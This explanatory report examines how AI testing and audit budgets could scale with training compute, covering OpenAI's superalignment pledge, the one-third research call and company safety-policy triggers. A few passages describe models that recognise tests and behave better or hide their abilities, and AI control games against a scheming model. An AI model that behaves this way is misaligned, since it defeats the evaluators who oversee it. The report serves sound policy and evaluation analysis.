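# Scaling AI Red-Teaming and Audit Budgets with Training Compute

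## What testing budgets are and why they might grow with a model

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and other failures, and governments and independent organisations also test some of them. A testing budget is the staff time, computing power and money used for this work. Some researchers and policy writers argue that it should rise with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a testing budget that rose in proportion to training compute would grow a hundredfold in just under three years.

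Some proposals cover only testing. Others cover all safety work, which includes testing, training models to refuse harmful requests, and research into how models work internally. Safety compute is the computing power used for all of this work.

### Terms and units

Red-teaming is the search for inputs or situations that make a model fail or cause harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its main advantage over a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is that a red team can adapt its attacks to the system being tested. The attackers may be people or other AI models. Testers often report the attack success rate, the percentage of test cases in which they make the model fail.

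Evaluation is a wider term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation running it. The paper reserves "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for its training compute. In the audits it proposes, outsiders with access to non-public information verify a developer's safety claims and evaluate its systems and practices against a standard. An audit can therefore cover things that querying a model would not reveal, such as how a company decides that a model is ready for release.

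The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. Running a finished model also takes operations, which are called inference compute. Testers use inference compute to run the model under test and, if they automate the attack, the attacking model too.

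A testing budget can be measured in staff hours, days before release, queries, FLOP or dollars, and any of these can run out first. Testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they had days instead of weeks with some models, and faced query caps that more money alone would not have lifted. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 runs of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) across nine models and nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. One full run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. The same article puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. One percent of the lower figure is $500,000, enough for about fifty PaperBench runs.

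### Three budget rules

Let C be training compute and B the testing budget in the same unit. Under a fixed sum, B stays the same whatever C is. Under a fixed share, B is a constant percentage of C. Under a third rule, B = k × C^a, where k is a constant and a, the scaling exponent, lies between 0 and 1. B then grows more slowly than C, so the ratio B/C, which equals k × C^(a − 1), falls as C rises.

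Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model and 10^24 FLOP, or 1 percent as much, to test it. The next model takes 100 times as much training compute.

| Rule | Testing compute for the first model | Testing compute for the second | Growth | Share of the second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | none | 0.01% |
| Fixed share | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 100-fold | 1% |
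| Compute to the power 0.3 | 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | about 4-fold | about 0.04% |

The last row follows from 100^0.3 = 10^0.6, which is about 3.98. Under the fixed share, testing the second model takes as much compute as training the first. The exponent of 0.3 is only an illustration. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) applies the same formula to the effort of bringing a model to a set safety target, and reports a measured exponent of 0.60 from one experiment on small models. The paper also allows for exponents above 1, in which case the effort needed would grow faster than a fixed share of training compute.

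These results depend on the unit used to measure the budget. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute, because chips improve. At that rate, cost grows about 36-fold while compute grows 100-fold, and so does a testing budget set as a fixed share of cost. A testing budget fixed in dollars would buy about three times as many operations by the end of that period, with chip performance per dollar rising 49 percent a year.

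### Arguments for growth

More capable models can do more things that testers have to check. Pistillo and colleagues add that such models are likely to have dangerous abilities not seen in earlier ones, and that rerunning last year's tests is therefore not enough. The new tests also tend to be longer. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) agents need for longer tasks. AISI ran agents with different token limits and compared the fewest tokens used to complete each task with the time a skilled person would need. Tokens rose as human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions.

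A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which affects the newest models most. On AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time from about 2 hours to 14. At the lower limit, that length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If test tokens grow with task length according to the measured exponents, the number of tokens needed to test a model at the edge of its ability multiplies by about 3.5 to 5.9 each year, close to the growth of training compute. This is the best evidence that testing budgets might need to grow roughly in proportion to training compute, but the increase is driven by task length, and training compute merely happens to be growing at a similar rate. The relationship between tokens and task length comes only from cybersecurity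 and software tasks. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Failures may also become harder to find. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, or hide what it can do, and testers then need more varied and realistic tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that the ability to tell tests from ordinary use grew with model size, following a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such pattern within two model families. That study scored how well probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect that the model was processing a test. In the Gemma 2 family, the score fell from 0.756 for the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.586 for the 27-billion-parameter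 model, where 0.5 is chance. Stronger models may need subtler tests, but these measurements do not show how fast a budget should grow.

Another argument starts from the stakes. Brundage and colleagues write that as capabilities improve, "the standard of analysis should increase proportionally". They mean the confidence that an audit should provide, which they do not translate into hours or dollars. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) includes a calculation suggesting that the number of tests does not grow in proportion to the stakes. Kaur asks how many tests without a failure a regulator needs before approving a model whose harm rate is either 1 percent or half that, with both equally likely at the outset. If releasing the worse model is ten times as bad as a needless delay, the answer is 458. If it is a hundred times as bad, the answer is 915, because the number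 of tests grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. The number grows much faster when the regulator wants to rule out rarer harms. If the higher possible harm rate is 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, the regulator needs 92,097 tests at the hundredfold ratio.

*The Sweet Lesson*, an online essay, makes a more general case for using compute on safety. It builds on "The Bitter Lesson", in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that make use of growing computing power win in the long run, and concludes that solutions to AI safety should also improve with compute. Most of its examples are not tests, but AI control comes close. In AI control, a red team plays against a blue team that defends a set of safeguards, and a longer game gives a more reliable estimate of how often a scheming model would succeed. The argument applies only if the result that a method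 approaches with unlimited compute is safe. A developer then has good reason to use more of the method as compute becomes cheaper, but the essay does not specify what share of compute to use or link the amount to the size of a training run.

### Arguments against proportional growth

Some testing costs depend little on the size of the model. Auditors who interview staff and examine a company's security do roughly the same work whether its last training run used 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower some audit costs but expect others to remain. Developing a new test is also largely a one-time expense. METR, a non-profit evaluator, collected 71 attempts by human experts to set a baseline for RE-Bench, its test of AI research skills, and can compare later models with the same baseline. These costs make a fixed share seem too large for very large models and too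 small for small ones. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, evaluating all 2,464 intermediate versions released for the small Pythia models could cost more than training the models did.

Larger models may also be easier to make robust, so that the cost of defending them grows more slowly than the cost of training them. Canale's exponent of 0.60 suggests this, but it describes the cost of fixing a model, and the cost of finding what needs fixing could grow at a different rate.

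Individual tests are also getting cheaper. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. An automated attacker of constant skill should become cheaper in the same way. But Cottier also reports that thorough evaluation of frontier models still costs millions of dollars a year, because testers want to know what the newest models can do at full effort, and the same abilities soon become cheap to access. By dropping redundant questions, evaluators have cut the compute needed for static benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports savings of only 2 to 3.5 times, and repeating each run eight times to get a reliable result would more than cancel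 them.

Cheaper tests can still miss important failures. According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the harms that testing misses are concentrated in languages other than English and in deployments outside the West. A developer could run many times more automated attacks without covering those languages and deployments any better.

### The rule of three

None of these arguments fixes how many tests are enough. Statistics gives one answer for the simplest case, in which testers try a model n times and see no failure. Let p be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5 percent:

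(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Drug researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975. Kaur applies it to AI. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent, or one in 174.

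If people use the model M times, the expected number of failures is M × p, which is below one only if p is less than 1/M. Since the tests only show that p is below about 3/n, n has to be at least 3M. This standard is loose, because an expected count of one still means a 63 percent chance of at least one failure. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 58M clean tests.

This calculation doesn't include training compute. The number of tests depends on how much the model is used, so a small model in a popular app needs far more tests than a huge one used by a few hundred researchers. Model size affects only the price of each query. If a test costs as much to run as an ordinary use, 3M tests cost three times as much as serving the M uses. One billion uses would require three billion clean tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that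 deployed models handle billions of queries a day, while test sets hold hundreds or thousands.

The rule also rests on assumptions that red-teaming often breaks:

- The tests are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and Kaur calculates that groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 carry only about 29 percent of the information that their number suggests. An expert who adapts each attempt to the last answer has run one trial, however many prompts it took.
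- The tests resemble real use. Without some link between the two, a clean result puts no limit on failures among ordinary users.
- The testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial with no recorded side effects to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked for them.
- The model is the same in both settings. It must not behave differently when it detects a test, and a developer who retrains it after finding a failure has to start the count again.

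Better methods can reduce the number of tests. Kaur gives an example, with invented figures, of a red-teaming campaign that would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. One failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response on a benchmark aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet done so, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to predict the risk across a much larger number. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and a slightly different test set can shift a forecast because each one is based on the ten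 riskiest queries in the sample.

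## Early proposals for a fixed share: training-run oversight, OpenAI's 20 percent and the one-third call

Three proposals from 2023 set a budget for testing or safety as a share of a larger total. The only one about testing alone, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, would have reserved part of every large training run for inspectors. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI systems, and 24 experts called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

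### Inspectors in the training run

The forum post proposed two thresholds for the amount of compute behind a model. Above the lower one, the Frontier threshold, a developer could train only while inspectors watched. Above the higher one, the Horizon threshold, training would be prohibited unless a supermajority of an international board of experts and every participating country approved it.

The inspectors would work for a government or an international body, specialise in evaluating frontier training runs, and have no conflict of interest with the developer. They would test the model for dangerous abilities at several points during training, and could pause the run if the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, though the developer could appeal. The inspectors would get a fixed fraction of the run's total compute budget for this work. The post does not specify the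 fraction or explain why it should stay the same from one run to the next. Models below the Frontier threshold could be tested after training, as long as their outputs had not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems.

Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a set schedule, and the expert board could vote to lower them when better algorithms made training more efficient. If a discovery let developers build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, lower thresholds would keep the new run under inspection, but the inspectors' budget, set as a fixed fraction, would cover only a tenth as many tests.

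A similar problem arises when a developer adapts an existing model. The post's thresholds apply to all the computation in a model's history since September 2021, including the training of its base model and of any models that produced its training data, but the inspectors' fraction applies only to the current run. If a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to adapt a base model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, the total for the thresholds is 1.01 × 10^26. At a fraction of 1 percent, inspectors would have had 10^24 FLOP to test the base model but only 10^22 to test the adapted one, which may be just as dangerous.

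### OpenAI's pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. A new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human expert, and then run it on a very large scale.

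OpenAI planned first to develop a way to train such a system, then to check the model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them. OpenAI called only this last step adversarial testing, although an automated search for bad behaviour is also red-teaming. The announcement did not divide the 20 percent among the steps, so it set no budget for testing.

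The pledge also left out most of the red-teaming that OpenAI was doing at the time. The announcement described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional to the new team's work. Leike told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and monitoring for abuse would continue as part of the work on ChatGPT.

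Leike told Wiblin that "secured" meant all the compute OpenAI could already use and everything it had ordered. Wiblin raised some people's concern that the 20 percent might end up small as the company's compute grew. Leike replied that the better comparison was with OpenAI's previous investment in alignment, and that the increase was much more than threefold. He also expected the company to provide more compute if the researchers had a good plan for using it. In another interview, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he gave mid-2027 as the deadline for solving the problem.

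### Whether OpenAI delivered the compute

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and moved its remaining members to other work. Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous...* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but these sources said managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute had stopped its more ambitious projects.

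The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike had written publicly after resigning that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed mainly about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

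It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had no timetable. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth. At an even pace of 5 percent a year, OpenAI should have provided a little over 4 percent of the July 2023 stock by the time it disbanded the team. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute. If that refers to the same stock, it is less than half of what an even pace required, though it would fit the slowest schedule.

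In a 2024 *Letter to OpenAI*, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, five US senators asked what steps the company was taking to meet the pledge or, if it did not plan to meet it, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise. Because the senators had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to meet the pledge, the company could answer without giving one.

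Kwon added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than one team. The record partly supports this. OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem, not necessarily for the new team. But that problem was superintelligence alignment. In August 2024 Altman wrote more broadly of "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in NDTV's version of the same article. Under that description OpenAI could count the testing of ChatGPT, which it had treated as separate in the 2023 announcement.

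### The call for one-third of research budgets

In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The journal *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024.

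The money would cover much more than tests. The revised paper lists research on overseeing AI systems, making them reliable in new situations and understanding how they work internally, as well as better evaluations of what models can do and how they are inclined to behave. It describes existing evaluations for dangerous abilities as spot-checks, which can show that a model has an ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. Developers therefore need large safety margins, which better tests would let them reduce. This is a reason to fund the development of new tests as well as more runs of existing ones.

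Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for spending far more on safety:

- The possible harms include large-scale loss of life and an irreversible loss of control over AI systems, and being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early.
- Bigger models will not solve these problems by themselves, and some of the problems may need breakthroughs.
- The field spends little on them now. The revised paper estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety.
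- Safety should receive funding comparable to the funding for AI capabilities.

Only the last of these comes close to explaining the one-third figure, and it doesn't quite fit. If a budget is split only between safety and capabilities, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities. The two shares would be equal only if another third went to something else, a possibility the paper does not discuss. The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* reports that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, which would give safety half of a two-part budget.

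The estimate of 1 to 3 percent can't be the source of the one-third figure either, because the October version already asked for one-third and did not include the estimate. The estimate also counts papers instead of money, and companies do not publish all of their research. TIME magazine reported that the paper's recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts from that May. The one-third call seems to have been a judgement about priorities that many researchers shared.

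### Shares of different things

A percentage means little until it is clear what it is a percentage of. These three proposals use very different quantities:

| Proposal | Share | Taken from | Pays for | Effect of growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Not named | Compute for one training run | Tests during the run | Grows with each run, up to the Horizon threshold |
| OpenAI | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Research on superintelligence alignment, including some testing | None |
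| Bengio and colleagues | At least one-third | AI research and development budget | Safety and ethical use, including evaluations | Grows only if the budget grows |

In the terms of the earlier comparison of budget rules, OpenAI's pledge was a fixed sum, although the company expressed it as a percentage. Let S be the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The pledge is then 0.2 × S, whatever the company acquires later. If its stock grows sixteenfold, the pledged amount as a share of the new stock is

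0.2 × S / (16 × S) = 0.0125, or 1.25 percent.

If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, its stock would grow sixteenfold over the four years of the pledge. If it grew fivefold each year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates for the training compute of frontier models, sixteenfold growth would take about 21 months. If OpenAI spread the pledged compute evenly over four years, each year's portion would be only 0.3 percent of the stock after sixteenfold growth.

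Altman's 2024 post referred to 20 percent of "the computing resources" and omitted the original limit to compute already secured. Read literally, this commits OpenAI to a constant share of whatever compute it has. In the same example, that would be 3.2 × S, sixteen times the original pledge.

The one-third call raises a different difficulty because it concerns money. According to Bengio and colleagues, each year investment in training the most advanced models was tripling and chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective. If research budgets grew at the same rate as that investment, a third of the budget could buy 4.2 times as much compute as the year before. But a company could spend the whole third on salaries and leave its safety researchers with hardly any chips. OpenAI, by contrast, pledged compute but no particular number of staff.

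### Numbers without a measured need

None of the proposals bases its share on an estimate of how much testing or research is needed. The forum post gives no number, and the one-third call relies on the general case for more spending. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why it chose 20 percent. Leike told Wiblin that simple ideas often work well with a lot of compute, and that he expected this to be partly true of alignment. But he did not think any existing method was ready to run at scale, so nobody could have calculated how much compute those methods would need.

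The compute needed to inspect a training run, at least, can be calculated. Suppose a run takes 10^26 FLOP and the model uses 10^12 FLOP per token. Inspectors test ten times during training whether the model can complete a dangerous task that would take a skilled person a week. AISI found that agents need billions of tokens for tasks of this length, so suppose each attempt takes 5 billion. By the rule of three, 300 independent attempts without a success would put the success rate below about 1 percent. Ten rounds of 300 attempts take 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 15 percent of the run.

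If the dangerous task takes a person an hour and the model 5 million tokens, the same number of attempts uses only 0.015 percent of the run's compute. The fraction inspectors need can therefore differ a thousandfold depending on the task they are testing for. A fixed fraction large enough for the week-long task would be far more than they need for the hour-long one.

### Can a round number still bind?

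A fixed share can be useful even if the number is arbitrary. When it is agreed in advance, safety researchers do not have to argue for each allocation against colleagues who want the same chips, and outsiders can ask whether the company has kept its word. OpenAI's pledge gave Kahn and the senators a definite figure to ask about, but it did not protect the team in the quarterly budget reviews. Kahn's sources said that when Sutskever stopped taking part, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute, which suggests that its allocation still depended on bargaining.

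Theory also offers some support for deciding on a share early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who divides a developer's growing compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the scenarios Gan tested, committing to a constant share before anyone knew how well safety research worked was only slightly worse than choosing one after finding out. The exception was safety research that also made models more capable, because it changed which allocations were available to the regulator.

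The regulator in Gan's model still chooses the share by comparing a range of values, so the result supports committing early but not a specific share such as 20 percent or one-third. The model also assumes that safety progress depends on the share of compute that safety research gets rather than the amount, which favours a constant share over a fixed amount like OpenAI's. The model covers only research, so its result does not directly apply to testing.

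In Gan's model, when the extra safety compute comes from customers' use, a regulator should generally provide more of it early, relative to what customers receive, because knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. OpenAI's pledge, however, allowed the company to leave most of the promised compute until the fourth year.

A binding rule also needs someone who can enforce it. The forum post's proposal would have let inspectors pause a run, so a developer who withheld the inspectors' compute would have risked delaying the whole project. OpenAI's promise and the one-third call had no comparable penalty. Some proposals from 2026 would set minimum shares of company compute by agreement or regulation, and they would need a way to count which compute goes to safety. Kahn's source said that OpenAI never had clear metrics for calculating even its own 20 percent.

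## Company rules that trigger tests when effective compute multiplies

In September 2023, AI companies began publishing policies that committed them to test their models for dangerous abilities. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the first versions of their policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned new tests whenever effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, had grown by a set multiple. Unlike a fixed share, which determines how much a developer spends on testing, these rules determine only when it tests.

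### How developers estimate effective compute

Better training methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. If a new method halves the compute needed, a model trained with it on 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, measured against the old method. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the amount a model would have needed without any improvement in training techniques.

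A developer can estimate effective compute by training several models of different sizes with the old method and measuring each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text it has not seen. A curve through these points gives the old method's expected loss for any amount of compute. The new model's effective compute is the amount the old method would need, according to this curve, to match the new model's loss.

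Suppose, for illustration, that loss falls in proportion to compute^(−0.05). The rise in effective compute since the last tested model, K, is then

K = (old loss / new loss)^20

A fourfold rise in effective compute lowers the loss by only 6.7 percent, and a doubling by 3.4 percent. An error of 1 percent in the measured loss changes K by about 20 percent. If the newest model lies beyond the largest one trained with the old method, the developer also has to extrapolate.

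Loss on general text is also a poor measure of a particular ability, such as hacking. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic planned to track performance on a weighted mix of relevant datasets, such as coding and science. It called the choice of method an open research question and said it might replace the measure. The estimate of effective compute covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic had no way to convert later gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and tools into effective compute, so it tracked those by months elapsed.

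### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2026

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run. It also had to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic tested for signs that a model was close to needing the next level of security and safeguards. If the signs appeared before those protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

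The company aimed to design tests that would give a warning when a model reached T/6, where T is the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. In the worst case, a model just below T/6 passes without a warning. The next tests are due at 4 × T/6, or about 0.67 × T, so effective compute can grow by another factor of 1.5 during testing before reaching T.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, and the 2025 version kept the new rule. The company would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. Either of two conditions was enough:

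- a fourfold rise in effective compute, measured by automated tests in risky fields
- six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing. Anthropic promised to make the preliminary check "routinely" but set no interval for it. It aimed to finish full assessments within about a month of a model crossing the threshold.

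Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the whole previous policy in February and no longer has an effective-compute trigger. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results for each model covered. If it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, it must also publish an analysis of that model's risks. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to do so. Anthropic kept this arrangement, with small changes, in version 3.4 of July 2026. The policy gives no number for "significantly", so outsiders can no longer work out from a model's compute when an analysis is due.

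### Lapses and reasons for loosening the rule

When it published the 2024 version, Anthropic listed several ways in which it had fallen short of the original policy:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. The company said the delay had improved the elicitation, the work to bring out a model's full ability.
- Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
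- In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no technique that could predict the buffer with confidence.
- It had replaced the example tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. A member of its alignment stress-testing team later wrote in an online discussion that the tests had significantly underestimated the models' abilities, but that the conclusion still held because the models were far enough below the thresholds.

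The weak elicitation matters more than the three days. A rule about timing doesn't stop a company from meeting every deadline with tests that are too weak to find anything. Anthropic said the three-month interval had made this problem worse because teams had to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods, so it moved to six months. A larger testing team might have met the old deadline without rushing, but the policy had no rule for team size.

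Anthropic gave a different reason for the 2026 rewrite. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore stopped promising to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. This argument is about pauses and safeguards, and it doesn't explain why the company should stop testing at set multiples of effective compute. Anthropic also said that AI was developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, which is more relevant to the change in testing.

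### The 1 percent in the 2023 policy

In the list of changes that accompanies its later policies, Anthropic wrote that in 2024 it had replaced some specific testing methods, such as "using 1% of compute for elicitation". In the 2023 policy, 1% was a limit in the definition of a dangerous model, not a fixed share of compute that Anthropic had to use for testing. To meet the definition, a model had to show certain abilities either immediately or after extra work "corresponding to less than 1% of the total training cost". Anthropic wanted the definition to cover what someone could do with a stolen model, and it expected that fine-tuning within this limit could almost certainly remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. For its own testing, Anthropic promised only to use close to its best elicitation techniques.

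The definition still affected the cost of testing, because ruling out every technique that costs less than 1 percent of training would require trying some that cost nearly that much. For a $100 million training run, one such attempt would cost up to $1 million, and the amount would grow with the cost of training.

The policy's only dollar budget for tests was much smaller. In its tests of autonomous abilities, Anthropic allowed up to about $1,000 of inference compute for each attempt at a task, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. With ten attempts at each of the five example tasks, a full round would cost at most about $50,000, not counting fine-tuning and staff. Anthropic planned to raise the limit to account for known techniques it had not yet implemented, but not in proportion to training compute.

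The 2024 version replaced the 1 percent with a requirement to match the effort of realistic attackers. The size of a test would depend on the attackers' resources, which do not necessarily grow at the same rate as training runs.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The tests would use versions of the model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, without safeguards. OpenAI set no calendar interval for the tests, though its testing team was to send management a monthly report.

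Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, had the longest testing interval. The company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned early-warning tests that a model would trigger while still at least a factor of six below a dangerous level. Because this buffer equaled the testing interval, a model that narrowly avoided a warning could reach the dangerous level just as the next tests were due. DeepMind's rule left no margin for training during the tests or for errors in the estimate, while Anthropic's left room for a further 1.5-fold rise.

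Both companies have since revised their policies. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability thresholds that determine when safeguards are needed. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce its risks before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must do this during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also describes "scalable evaluations" and the need to check that they measure the right things.

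DeepMind has published three more versions, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The latest, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out in April. The company still ties its safeguards to Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. A model can reach thresholds like these with any amount of compute, so a developer needs some other basis for deciding when to test.

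### How the number of tests grows

Let F be the total rise in effective compute, and let k be the multiple that triggers a round of tests. The number of rounds is

log F / log k

In a footnote to its 2026 policy, Anthropic gave an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. The table shows how often each company's original rule would require tests at that rate.

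| Company | Trigger | Rounds over a 100-fold rise | Time between rounds at ninefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Doubling | 6.6 | 3.8 months |
| Anthropic | Fourfold | 3.3 | 7.6 months |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold | 2.6 | 9.8 months |

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of effective compute. A 10,000-fold rise requires only twice as many rounds as a 100-fold rise.

In this example, Anthropic's deadlines of three months in the 2023 policy and six months in the 2024 version would usually have come before the compute trigger, because effective compute takes 7.6 months to rise fourfold. The trigger matters more when progress is faster. Anthropic's footnote also describes progress at twice the rate, with effective compute growing 81-fold in a year. It would then rise fourfold every 3.8 months, well before the six-month deadline. At that rate, under the 2026 rules, effective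 compute could grow ninefold between two Risk Reports six months apart, although releasing a much more capable model would require an earlier analysis.

None of these rules fixes the size of a round. If every round costs the same, a fourfold trigger multiplies the cost of one round by 3.3 over a 100-fold rise, and testing shrinks as a share of training compute. A developer could instead make each round a constant share, s, of the compute used up to that point. If all the growth comes from extra training compute, C, the total is

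s × C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ...) = 1.33 × s × C

The total is 2 × s × C with a doubling trigger and 1.2 × s × C with a sixfold trigger. Switching from the sixfold trigger to the doubling trigger therefore adds about two-thirds to the total, while doubling s, the share spent on each round, adds 100 percent. The size of a round affects the testing budget more than the difference between the three companies' intervals does, but the companies did not specify how large a round should be.

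### Why fourfold?

In a 2023 statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic said its tests take place "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". Each interval multiplies effective compute by the same number. This spacing makes some sense if loss follows a curve like the one above, because every fourfold rise in effective compute then lowers the loss by the same percentage.

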